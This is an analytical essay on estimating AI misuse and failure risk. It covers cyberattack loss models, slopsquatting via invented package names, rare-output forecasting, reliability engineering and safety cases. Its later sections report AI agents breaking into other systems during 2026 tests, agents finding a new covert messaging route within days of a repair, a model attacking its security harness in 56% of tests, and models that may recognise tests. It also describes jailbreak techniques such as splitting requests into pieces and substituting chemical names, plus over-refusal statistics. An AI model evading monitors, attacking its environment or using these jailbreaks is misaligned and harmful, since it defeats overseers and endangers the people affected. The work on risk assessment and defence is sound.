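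An attacker who wants to research only the most promising people must first recognise them. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable, and he needs one attack in 20 to pay off, he must find a sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Herley's figures for mammograms imply that a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that these attackers need wealth to be visible and concentrated among few people. Without good signs, attackers never target most of the people who would fall for an attack.

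Thieves may earn little even from a successful break-in, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. According to Herley, thieves are therefore limited less by the supply of stolen passwords than by the number of people willing to pass the money on.

This argument helps explain why misuse for profit can stay rare for years, but it is also a reason to distrust past data as a guide to future misuse. If an AI agent could find a dog's name for 5 cents instead of $5, the attack would earn 5 cents per person, or $50,000 from a million people. The passwords would be no weaker, and the data would contain no warning because nobody had found the attack worth trying. The argument also covers only attackers who want money, and someone who wants to poison a water supply may be willing to lose money.

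### Rare and very large losses

Even if the number of incidents is steady, the harm may not be. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied attacks worldwide since 1968. The usual view was that the deadliest attacks were outliers, different in kind from the many that kill or injure a few people. In an earlier paper, Clauset and Young, in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, had used a database of over 19,000 events to argue that small and large attacks fit a single curve, called a power law:

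P(x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here *x* is the number of casualties, and α describes how quickly attacks become rarer as they get worse. For illustration, if α is 2.5 and every attack causes at least one casualty, about 3% of attacks cause ten or more and 0.1% cause 100 or more. The worst 1% of attacks then account for about 22% of all casualties. When α is below 3, the variance is infinite, so one very bad event can noticeably change the average even after thousands of incidents.

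A power law also lets forecasters learn something about extreme events from common ones, as seismologists do with small earthquakes (*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, 2009).

The conflict between states and terrorists may explain why planned attacks produce such a regular curve. In this explanation, which *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) attributes to Clauset and colleagues, the two sides compete over which plans are carried out, and larger plans are exponentially less likely to survive.

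In an invented version, a plot's potential casualties double with each month of planning, and 35% of plots escape detection each month. Potential casualties take 6.6 months to grow a hundredfold, and about 0.1% of plots last that long, the same proportion as in the example above. If the police improve and only 25% of plots escape detection each month, the proportion falls to 0.01%. The curve is therefore regular only while plotters and police keep performing at the same level. Many other processes also produce power laws, so a good fit doesn't prove this explanation is right.

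Insurers had to put a price on terrorism risk after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An article in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, describes their experience 13 years later. Robert Hartwig, an insurance economist, told a US House subcommittee that accurately estimating the frequency of attacks was extraordinarily difficult and in many circumstances perhaps impossible. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which builds models for insurers, used game theory in its first terrorism model in 2002 because it thought the methods for natural catastrophes weren't good enough.

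By 2014, Gordon Woo of RMS was describing US terrorism insurance as essentially insurance against the failure of counter-terrorism. Larger plots are more likely to leak, and RMS estimated that a ten-person plot had a 5% chance of escaping detection. If each member independently gives the plot away with the same probability, that probability is about 26%, and a two-person plot would have a 55% chance of escaping.

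An insurer using these numbers would have to revise them if AI let two people carry out a plot that now takes ten. The police would catch far fewer such plots unless the company running the AI system noticed what the two were doing.

### What developers' reports leave out

AI developers publish reports on misuse they have caught. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites one from Anthropic as evidence that AI systems had given cyber attackers meaningful help. Such reports can show that a kind of misuse happens, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it happens.

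Suppose a company has 1,000 misusers and catches 10% of them, so it reports 100. The next year it has only 700 but catches 20%, so it reports 140. The reported number has risen by 40% even though there are 30% fewer misusers. The reports also leave out people who misuse a model on their own computers, where no developer can see them.

A company could estimate how many misusers it has missed by comparing two detection methods. If one method finds 100 misusers, the other finds 80, and 20 appear on both lists, the second method has caught a fifth of the first group. If it catches a fifth of all misusers, there are 400. But this assumes that the methods work independently. If another 600 people know how to avoid both, the estimate will still be 400. Those 600 may well be the most capable misusers, whom the company has most reason to worry about.

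Murray and colleagues found similar gaps in data on ordinary cybercrime. Attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they detect, and some keep quiet to protect their reputations.

### Models of cyber misuse

Despite these gaps, Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors:

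annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by 30%, the loss would nearly triple, to about $57 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16.

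Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers. On ransomware, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than Claude's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

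The AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine models. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to research targets and write personalized emails. In Herley's account, that work was too expensive to do in bulk.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They didn't model how defenders might respond, and they think extreme losses need separate treatment. They also assumed that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards, and suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance of getting past them.

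That extra factor would help describe a single year, but not predict the effect of a new safeguard, because attackers may respond in ways that change the other four factors. Murray and colleagues accept that their models will need constant revision as attackers, defenders and police adapt to one another. They mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data, but increasingly just steals it.

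### Forecasting rare answers from small samples

A developer can also try to predict rare failures before releasing a model. A test with 1,000 requests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million, and the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get more information from each request by measuring how likely it is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refuses.

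They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of requests. If *p* is that highest probability, −ln *p* shrinks by roughly the same ratio each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the ratio is two thirds.

| Requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
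| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is imprecise, but it would distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. The Claude models they tested are long out of date.

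Many small probabilities can also add up, as they did for the misuser with 300 tries, so the total risk can be high even if no single request looks dangerous.

The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers, and that misusers don't adjust their wording to the model's replies. It therefore suits a crowd of independent misusers, but not a misuser who learns from each refusal or a crowd that has just found a shared prompt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest updating the forecasts with live data, which would help if the requests change gradually but may be too slow if a prompt spreads from one forum post to thousands of users in a day.

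### Invented package names

Misusers can also exploit a model's mistakes. Programmers install software packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can add a package, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a package name that coding assistants invent. This attack is called slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

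An invented package name is not much use to an attacker unless the model repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. They found that 43% of the names reappeared every time and 39% never did, a split that an average would hide.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Invented packages made up 3.6% to 5.0% of their package mentions, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the others. Weaker models still invent packages more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented about 25% of their Python packages. Letting them look up information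 first cut this to about 12%.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. Each appeared 26 times on average in about 200,000 answers, compared with 1.7 times for the others. An attacker who registered invented names at random would reach few programmers. Comparing several models first could make the same number of registrations about nine times as effective. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale would cost about $1,160.

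Although registering a name costs little, people registered only 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during that time, but the names on it were no more likely to be registered than the others. The comparison could reliably have detected only a rise in the registration rate to about 10% or more, so publication may have had a smaller effect. At least one of the newly registered packages contained malware. Others may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep the names from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

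Florêncio and Herley's argument may explain the low number. Registration is free, but a name that appears once in 100,000 answers may bring in too few victims to be worth the effort. If so, the number could rise quickly as more people or AI agents install packages without checking them.

A company that tracks only its model's error rate could miss such a change. The usual test counts a package name as invented if it isn't in the registry, so once an attacker registers the name, the test counts it as correct. The measured error rate then falls just as the mistake becomes dangerous. Churilov avoided this by checking whether each package existed before the model suggested it.

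Registries can reduce the risk by blocking the names that models invent most often. PyPI already blocks some names, and four of the 104 belong to an organisation's own section of npm, where outsiders can't register names. Attackers could move to the remaining names, but each would reach far fewer programmers. They could also search for new names with an automated testing tool like the one described in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which draws more distinct invented names out of models than earlier methods did.

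## When is reliability engineering enough?

No attacker is trying to exploit most AI mistakes, and for these a count of past failures may be all an assessor needs. But if a model invents a package name and an attacker registers it, the name becomes dangerous even though the model's measured error rate falls.

In one hypothetical deployment, a town council uses an AI tool to transcribe its meetings, and a clerk checks each transcript against the recording before publishing it. In another, a software company gives a coding agent production credentials, the login details that let it change the live systems customers use. Both organisations have measured how often their system fails and want to base next year's plans on that failure rate.

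### Counting failures

The most direct approach is to treat an AI system like any other machine that engineers can repair. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, divide a system into five parts and multiply the probabilities that each will work without failure for a given time:

R(system) = R(data) × R(model) × R(computing) × R(software) × R(people)

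If each part has a 99% chance of getting through a month without failing, the system has about a 95% chance. Mishra and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the parts fail independently. It also includes people only as parts that can fail, so it leaves out the benefit of a council clerk who catches the tool's mistakes.

Mishra and colleagues try the approach on incidents from OpenAI's public status page between May and October 2024. ChatGPT's software had 17 incidents in 173 days, so the mean time between failures was about ten days. (Their table gives a failure rate of 9.8 a day, but 17 incidents in 173 days is about 0.1 a day.) Surges in demand caused nine of the incidents. The mean time between failures helps customers plan for outages. But Mishra and colleagues also count incorrect and malicious outputs as failures, and a status page is a poor record of those, so a chatbot could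 recommend a wrong dose every day without changing the incident count.

The paper also borrows the "bathtub curve", in which a new machine fails often, settles into a low, steady failure rate, and then fails more often again as it wears out. AI models don't wear out physically, but their accuracy can fall as the world changes. The paper therefore proposes measuring the mean time to data drift, which is how long it takes for inputs to differ significantly from the training data. If drift takes 18 months on average, the council might retest its tool every year.

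The curve works less well for attacks, because an attacker who finds an input that works will use it again. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless list malicious inputs among the random failures in the curve's flat middle section. *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, a post on the policy site OECD.AI, makes much the same case for reliability engineering, and suggests that regulators require companies to report incidents so that engineers have failures to count. It also describes the method as "not a cure-all" and notes that many risks appear only after deployment.

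### Estimating without a record

The software company's agent has never deleted a customer database, so the company has no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood. Wisakanto and colleagues developed a version of PRA for AI that is meant for such cases. Assessors give each risk a broad range of likelihood, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 100, instead of an exact probability.

Assessors begin by looking for hazards in four categories. Three cover the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, and its affordances, which include its tools and access. The fourth covers the people, institutions and natural systems it could harm. Assessors take one item at a time, hold the others fixed, and ask what would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level. For example, an agent with the same skills but a more powerful login might be able to delete the backups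 as well as the database. Assessors then examine pairs of items, since two features that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

Next, assessors trace the steps from each hazard to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an outsider adds a document with hidden instructions to a collection that an AI system searches. The system later retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends private data to the outsider. Assessors can work forward from the system's ability to add documents, using an event tree, or backward from the loss of private data, using a fault tree. Working in both directions may reveal routes that one direction would miss.

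Finally, assessors give each pathway a likelihood and a severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

The bands can become very wide when a pathway has several steps. Suppose the company thinks the agent misunderstands between one task in 100 and one in 10. It also thinks that a misunderstanding leads to a destructive command between one time in 1,000 and one in 100, and that the backups then fail between one time in 100 and one in 10. Multiplying the low ends gives one lost database per 10 million tasks, and multiplying the high ends gives one per 10,000. At 100 tasks a day, the chance of losing a database within a year is between 0.4% and 97%.

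Wisakanto and colleagues accept this kind of imprecision because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The calculation also shows where better evidence would help most, and the company can test the backups right away. But the report card describes the system on the day of the assessment. If the agent or an attacker can find new pathways, assessors have to look for those as well as update the old numbers.

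### Safety of the whole system

Khlaaf would start by asking where and how people will use the system. Self-driving car engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car should work, such as motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf extends this idea to other AI systems and combines it with MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety. Assessors identify hazards within the domain, decide how much risk is tolerable, and design measures to reduce the rest.

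Each use needs its own assessment. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and Khlaaf thinks assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable task would be as unproductive as assessing an aircraft for every condition. A hospital that wanted to use the council's transcription tool for dictating prescriptions would need a new assessment, even though the model is the same.

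Khlaaf also objects to using threat modelling as the main framework, because it is designed to protect a system from outsiders, and people also need protection from the system. She would treat a threat as one kind of hazard and put threat models inside the wider safety assessment. This suits the coding agent, which could destroy a database with no outsider involved. However, listing an attack as a hazard doesn't make its likelihood easier to estimate, and her paper leaves that problem out of scope. She acknowledges that many software safety techniques don't yet transfer to AI, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

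Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion hours, so demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take around 115,000 years.

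Aircraft engineers avoid this by studying the design. If they have good reason to believe a system has few or no faults, *n* hours without a failure can justify confidence in about 10*n* more. A first year with 100,000 hours of flying then requires 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. If the first year goes well, it provides evidence for the second.

Nobody understands large AI models well enough to take this shortcut. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with guards, which are simpler systems that can block or correct its actions. The software company could write a short conventional program that rejects any command to delete more than 100 records. Engineers can check such a program line by line. But some guards need AI themselves. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise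 other vehicles. In those cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several layers with different designs, although different models often make the same mistakes.

### Accidents, attacks and evidence

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) recommends assessing the same system with probabilities for accidents and worst-case analysis for attacks, because an attacker may be able to cause every time a failure that occurs by accident once in a million times.

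They would also judge each safeguard separately against accidents and attacks. Qi and colleagues argue that training chatbots to refuse harmful requests prevents a lot of accidental harm, even though attackers can easily get past it and critics sometimes call it worthless for that reason. A company with such a safeguard should keep it, but shouldn't claim that it stops attackers.

Some cases are hard to classify as random or adversarial. In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, and many people enter hostile prompts out of curiosity or for fun. Mishra and colleagues treat Tay as an early example of a failure that better design and testing should prevent. That is partly right, but people who enjoy provoking a chatbot may look for another way to do it after the developer fixes the first.

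*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) focuses more on when developers collect their evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The paper criticises safety cases for advanced AI for mostly arguing that a finished model is safe because pre-release tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The paper calls for AI safety cases to run from the start of development until the developer retires the system.

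Their worked example applies this to two hazards, a model that only appears to share its developers' aims and a model that can help people make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, the argument needs evidence of controls during development, at release and afterwards.

Some risk will remain. Under a British principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the principle helps with existential risks, whose severity would otherwise appear infinite, but it is hard to see how, since any reduction in an infinite risk would be worth any finite cost.

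They also say a developer might accept as residual risk the covert actions that remained after OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model to avoid them. But that model may have behaved better partly because it recognised that it was being tested, so the developer might be accepting a larger risk than it had measured.

### Six conditions

All these positions leave some room for failure rates. An organisation that plans with one is using a simple formula:

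expected loss = number of uses × failure rate × average loss per failure

For last year's figures to give a good estimate of next year's loss, six conditions have to hold:

1. The operational profile is stable, so people will keep using the system for the same mix of tasks.
2. The tests are exchangeable with real use, so the system fails as often in one as in the other.
3. The loss from a single failure has a limit that the organisation can afford.
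4. Feedback is fast enough for someone to notice and correct errors before the losses build up.
5. Engineers know how often the safeguards fail together.
6. Little or nothing selects for ways past the safeguards.

A stable operational profile and realistic tests make the failure rate accurate. A limit on losses makes the average loss meaningful, because a few failures can then give a fair idea of how large the next loss will be. Fast feedback matters when the estimate is wrong. Multiplying the miss rates of several safeguards requires knowing how dependent the safeguards are on one another.

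Selection by an attacker can undermine all the other conditions. An attacker can choose inputs that ordinary users never enter and tests never covered, aim for the most damaging failure, hide it from whoever is checking, and look for a weakness that the safeguards share.

The conditions don't have to hold perfectly. If the council would keep its tool whether the tool published 5 errors per meeting or 15, an estimate off by a factor of three is good enough.

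### When mistakes are cheap

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) that if losses are limited and feedback is fast, developers don't have to guarantee good behaviour on inputs the system has never seen. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. When the inputs change in such a situation, the system makes some mistakes, people notice them, and the next round of training corrects them.

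The cost of being wrong is roughly

loss before correction = failures per day × loss per failure × days until correction

Suppose a shop expects its chatbot to make 10 mistakes a day, each costing $2. A new product line raises the number to 50 a day, and the shop takes ten days to notice and fix the problem. The mistakes cost $1,000 instead of the expected $200, which is annoying but harmless. If each mistake cost $20,000, the same 500 mistakes would cost $10 million.

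The argument assumes that someone can recognise a bad decision. If people approve answers that only look good, retraining will produce more such answers. Small decisions can also combine to cause serious harm. An agent might weaken a password rule one day and open a network connection the next. Neither change may cause serious harm on its own, but together they could let someone steal customer records.

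Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to society in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They prefer resilience to policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. A model that writes a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put much of the defence downstream of the model, for example in email filters. This approach still takes attackers into account, and Narayanan also co-wrote the paper by Qi and colleagues.

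Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend resilience for new technologies where some failures are acceptable and people can learn from them. They don't think it can be applied directly to systems that are "too important to fail", because nobody can recover from an irreversible catastrophe, but they would use it there to detect near misses early. Much of the disagreement over whether resilience is enough is therefore about which AI failures people could recover from.

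### The two deployments

| Condition | Council's transcription tool | Agent with production credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Stable operational profile | Until new people speak at meetings | Changes with each project |
| Tests exchangeable with use | Yes, if it tests on real recordings | Doubtful, as the agent may recognise a test |
| Limited loss per failure | Yes, it can correct a transcript | No |
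| Fast feedback | After every meeting | Too late for an irreversible action |
| Known dependence between safeguards | Only if someone rechecks the clerk's work | Unknown until the company tests it |
| Little selection against safeguards | Usually | No, if the agent looks for ways around obstacles |

For the council, the first assumption to fail is that the operational profile is stable. Suppose the tool makes 50 errors per meeting that change a sentence's meaning. The clerk catches 45 and publishes five. After an election, new councillors arrive whose accents the tool handles badly, and its errors triple to 150. If the clerk still catches 90%, the council publishes 15 errors. But the clerk also makes 135 corrections instead of 45, so the problem is obvious after one meeting. The council can correct the published transcript and retest the tool on the new voices.

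Dependence between the tool and the clerk could go unnoticed for longer. Suppose 40 of the original 50 errors are obvious nonsense, and the clerk catches all of them. The other 10 are plausible sentences, and the clerk catches half. A new version of the tool eliminates the nonsense, which cuts its errors from 50 to 10. Anyone who still assumes that the clerk misses 10% of errors will expect one published error, but there will still be five because the clerk misses half of the plausible ones. A second person could discover this by rechecking a few transcripts.

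The council should ask how the supplier trains the transcription tool, even though nobody is trying to get errors past the clerk. If the supplier rewards the tool for needing fewer corrections, training will favour both accurate transcripts and errors that clerks overlook. If it doesn't, measuring the failure rate and occasionally rechecking transcripts should be enough.

For the coding agent, the limit on losses fails first, as soon as the company gives it the credentials. Suppose the agent fails on one task in 1,000, or about 37 times a year. Most failures cost $500 to fix, but one failure in 1,000 destroys a database and costs $20 million. The company will probably see no such loss for years and conclude that failures cost it about $18,000 a year. But the average failure costs about $20,500, so the expected loss is about $750,000 a year.

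More testing would reveal this slowly, since after 100 failures there would still be a 90% chance that none had destroyed a database. The company could limit the loss more quickly by keeping backups where the agent's credentials don't work. If a deleted database then costs $50,000 in lost business, the average failure costs about $550 and the expected loss is about $20,000 a year. That is close to the company's original estimate, although the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

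This assumes that the agent can't reach the backups. The company shouldn't estimate how often this barrier will fail by counting ordinary mistakes, because the agent may find a way around it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found another way to exchange messages within days of a repair. The company should instead give testers the agent's credentials and have them try to reach the backups, and repeat this whenever it changes the agent or its access. The failure rate is still useful for the $500 mistakes, as long as the barrier holds.

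## What does it cost to assume too little or too much adversarial pressure?

If the software company pays testers to attack its backups after every change to the agent, it may waste money guarding against something the agent would never have tried. If it skips the tests, it saves the fees but may lose a database. Organisations make both kinds of mistake, and the people who decide often don't bear the losses.

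### Malware in a safety system

Refineries have emergency shutdown systems, which stop the plant when conditions become dangerous. A promotional clip played in an episode of the podcast Darknet Diaries claims that one make, Triconex, had run for more than 600 million hours without failing when needed. That record is good evidence about worn parts and loose wires but hardly any evidence about attackers, because attacks on such systems were almost unknown.

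In June 2017, a Triconex controller shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. E&E News reported that specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller on site and took it back to their lab. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

On 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again. This time, engineers looked beyond the controllers and found strange traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Investigators then discovered malicious software, later named Triton, in at least six controllers.

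The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence research institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to make the safety system behave unsafely while it appeared to work normally. They also allege that when the group installed Triton, it caused a fault that triggered both shutdowns. No court has ruled on these allegations.

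An attack like this invalidates the arithmetic of a fault tree. Suppose the pressure in a plant becomes dangerous once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails on one such occasion in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the plant can expect one disaster in 10,000 years. But attackers who control both the shutdown system and the system that regulates pressure can disable the first and then use the second to raise the pressure. The attackers at Petro Rabigh had broken into both systems, according to E&E News.

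Analysts now consider the first shutdown, in June, a missed opportunity. It was reasonable to suspect a broken controller, since controllers do break, and a full security investigation would have been expensive. But the engineers could have checked the network traffic in June for far less than the August shutdown cost. That shutdown lasted over a week, and Petro Rabigh had sales of more than $9 billion a year, or about $170 million a week, although only part of the plant stopped at first and a company can make up some of its lost sales later.

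The attackers could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in "program" mode, which allows changes to their code. Switching the controllers out of that mode would have cost almost nothing, but leaving them in it may seem a minor lapse to someone worried about worn-out parts.

The attackers also responded to the repair, which a broken part would not do. When the plant changed its passwords and began sending login codes by text message, they changed the phone numbers on some accounts so that the codes came to them.

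The plant lost some production, and E&E News reports no injuries. The investigators' worst case was an explosion or a release of toxic gas, which would have harmed the workers first. A mistake in the malware exposed the attackers before they were ready to use it.

### Fixed tests and new attacks

AI developers can make the same mistake by trusting a safeguard's score on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

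Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have done much better, but new attacks have got past them too. These AI models read requests to a chatbot and its answers, and block dangerous material. Developers train them on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the classifiers blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The set included some types of attack that the classifiers hadn't seen in training.

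Further tests showed that people could get past the classifiers if they kept trying. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes 695,000 attempts against an earlier generation of the classifiers. Testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, each of which got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Four of them worked on all eight and took an average of 27 hours to find. Some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others made the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words.

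Thirteen in 695,000 is about one in 53,000, which would be an excellent failure rate for a random hazard. But an attacker can reuse a jailbreak, so the 27-hour average is more useful, though it covers only the people who took part. Experts outside the programme later used automated tools to find jailbreaks for all eight questions in a newer system that the regular testers hadn't fully broken.

The safeguards still made misuse harder. When Cunningham and colleagues used two such jailbreaks on a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A misuser who got past the classifiers this way would therefore have had a less capable assistant.

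### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks. It did not restart a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August, and it delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

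OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped its advanced models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then had to decide for each workload whether it could restart. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum.

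It does give a figure for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. At that rate, monitoring would add about $1 million to every $5 million spent on running the models. Staff also have to respond to alerts. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

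*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks in which models train, for several weeks. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and an outside company had misconfigured that environment.

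Anthropic and OpenAI had both already taken extensive precautions, but still assumed too little adversarial pressure in one place. In April of that year, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features. But this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. OpenAI had likewise concentrated its monitoring on the internal use and training of its most advanced models, which it considered the highest-risk work.

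Only part of the cost of the pauses came from that mistake, because stronger isolation and more monitoring would have cost money in any case. The mistake added the cost of stopping many projects at once and checking them under pressure, and it also harmed other organisations. Neither company has published figures that separate the added costs from the rest.

We also don't know how much the delays improved safety. OpenAI later gave its models very hard hacking tasks, along with tempting chances to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but some of the improvement may come from Astra recognising the tests.

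### Refusals and computing costs

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break the first version of their classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of their dangerous questions. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it too cautious for the company to realistically use.

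An improved version of the classifiers, designed to block information about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. An "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with the request, which makes coded language easier to spot. A cascade checks every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The final system is also a cascade, but its first check reuses calculations the chatbot already made while writing its answer.

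| System | Refusals in ordinary use | Computing cost, compared with earlier classifiers | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 |

The 3.5% is a share of what the earlier classifiers added to the cost of running the model. If they added about 23.7%, as Sharma and colleagues' classifiers did, the final system would add about 0.8%.

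The savings are better established than the gain in security. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the cascade, testers would have found an average of 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. This calculation favors the claim of better security because it treats jailbreaks as random events, although testers learn as they go.

A cascade lets a system flag far more exchanges than it refuses. The first check in the final system flagged about 5.5% of traffic, but users didn't notice because it only sent those exchanges for a closer look. If it had refused them all, the refusal rate would have been about 100 times higher.

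Even a low average refusal rate can burden particular users. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and refuses 0.05% of them, or 500. If 1% of the conversations are about chemistry or biology, and all the refusals are among these, the chatbot refuses 5% of those conversations. A chemistry teacher might then give up on it, while most people never see a refusal. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

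If one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt at misuse, there are only ten attempts a day. Even if the filter catches all ten, 490 of the 500 daily refusals, or 98%, affect legitimate users.

Over-refusal also occurs in models without separate classifiers. Cui and colleagues built *OR-Bench* (2024), a large collection of harmless requests that look harmful, and found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Better training may weaken this trade-off. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that, by its own assessment, Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

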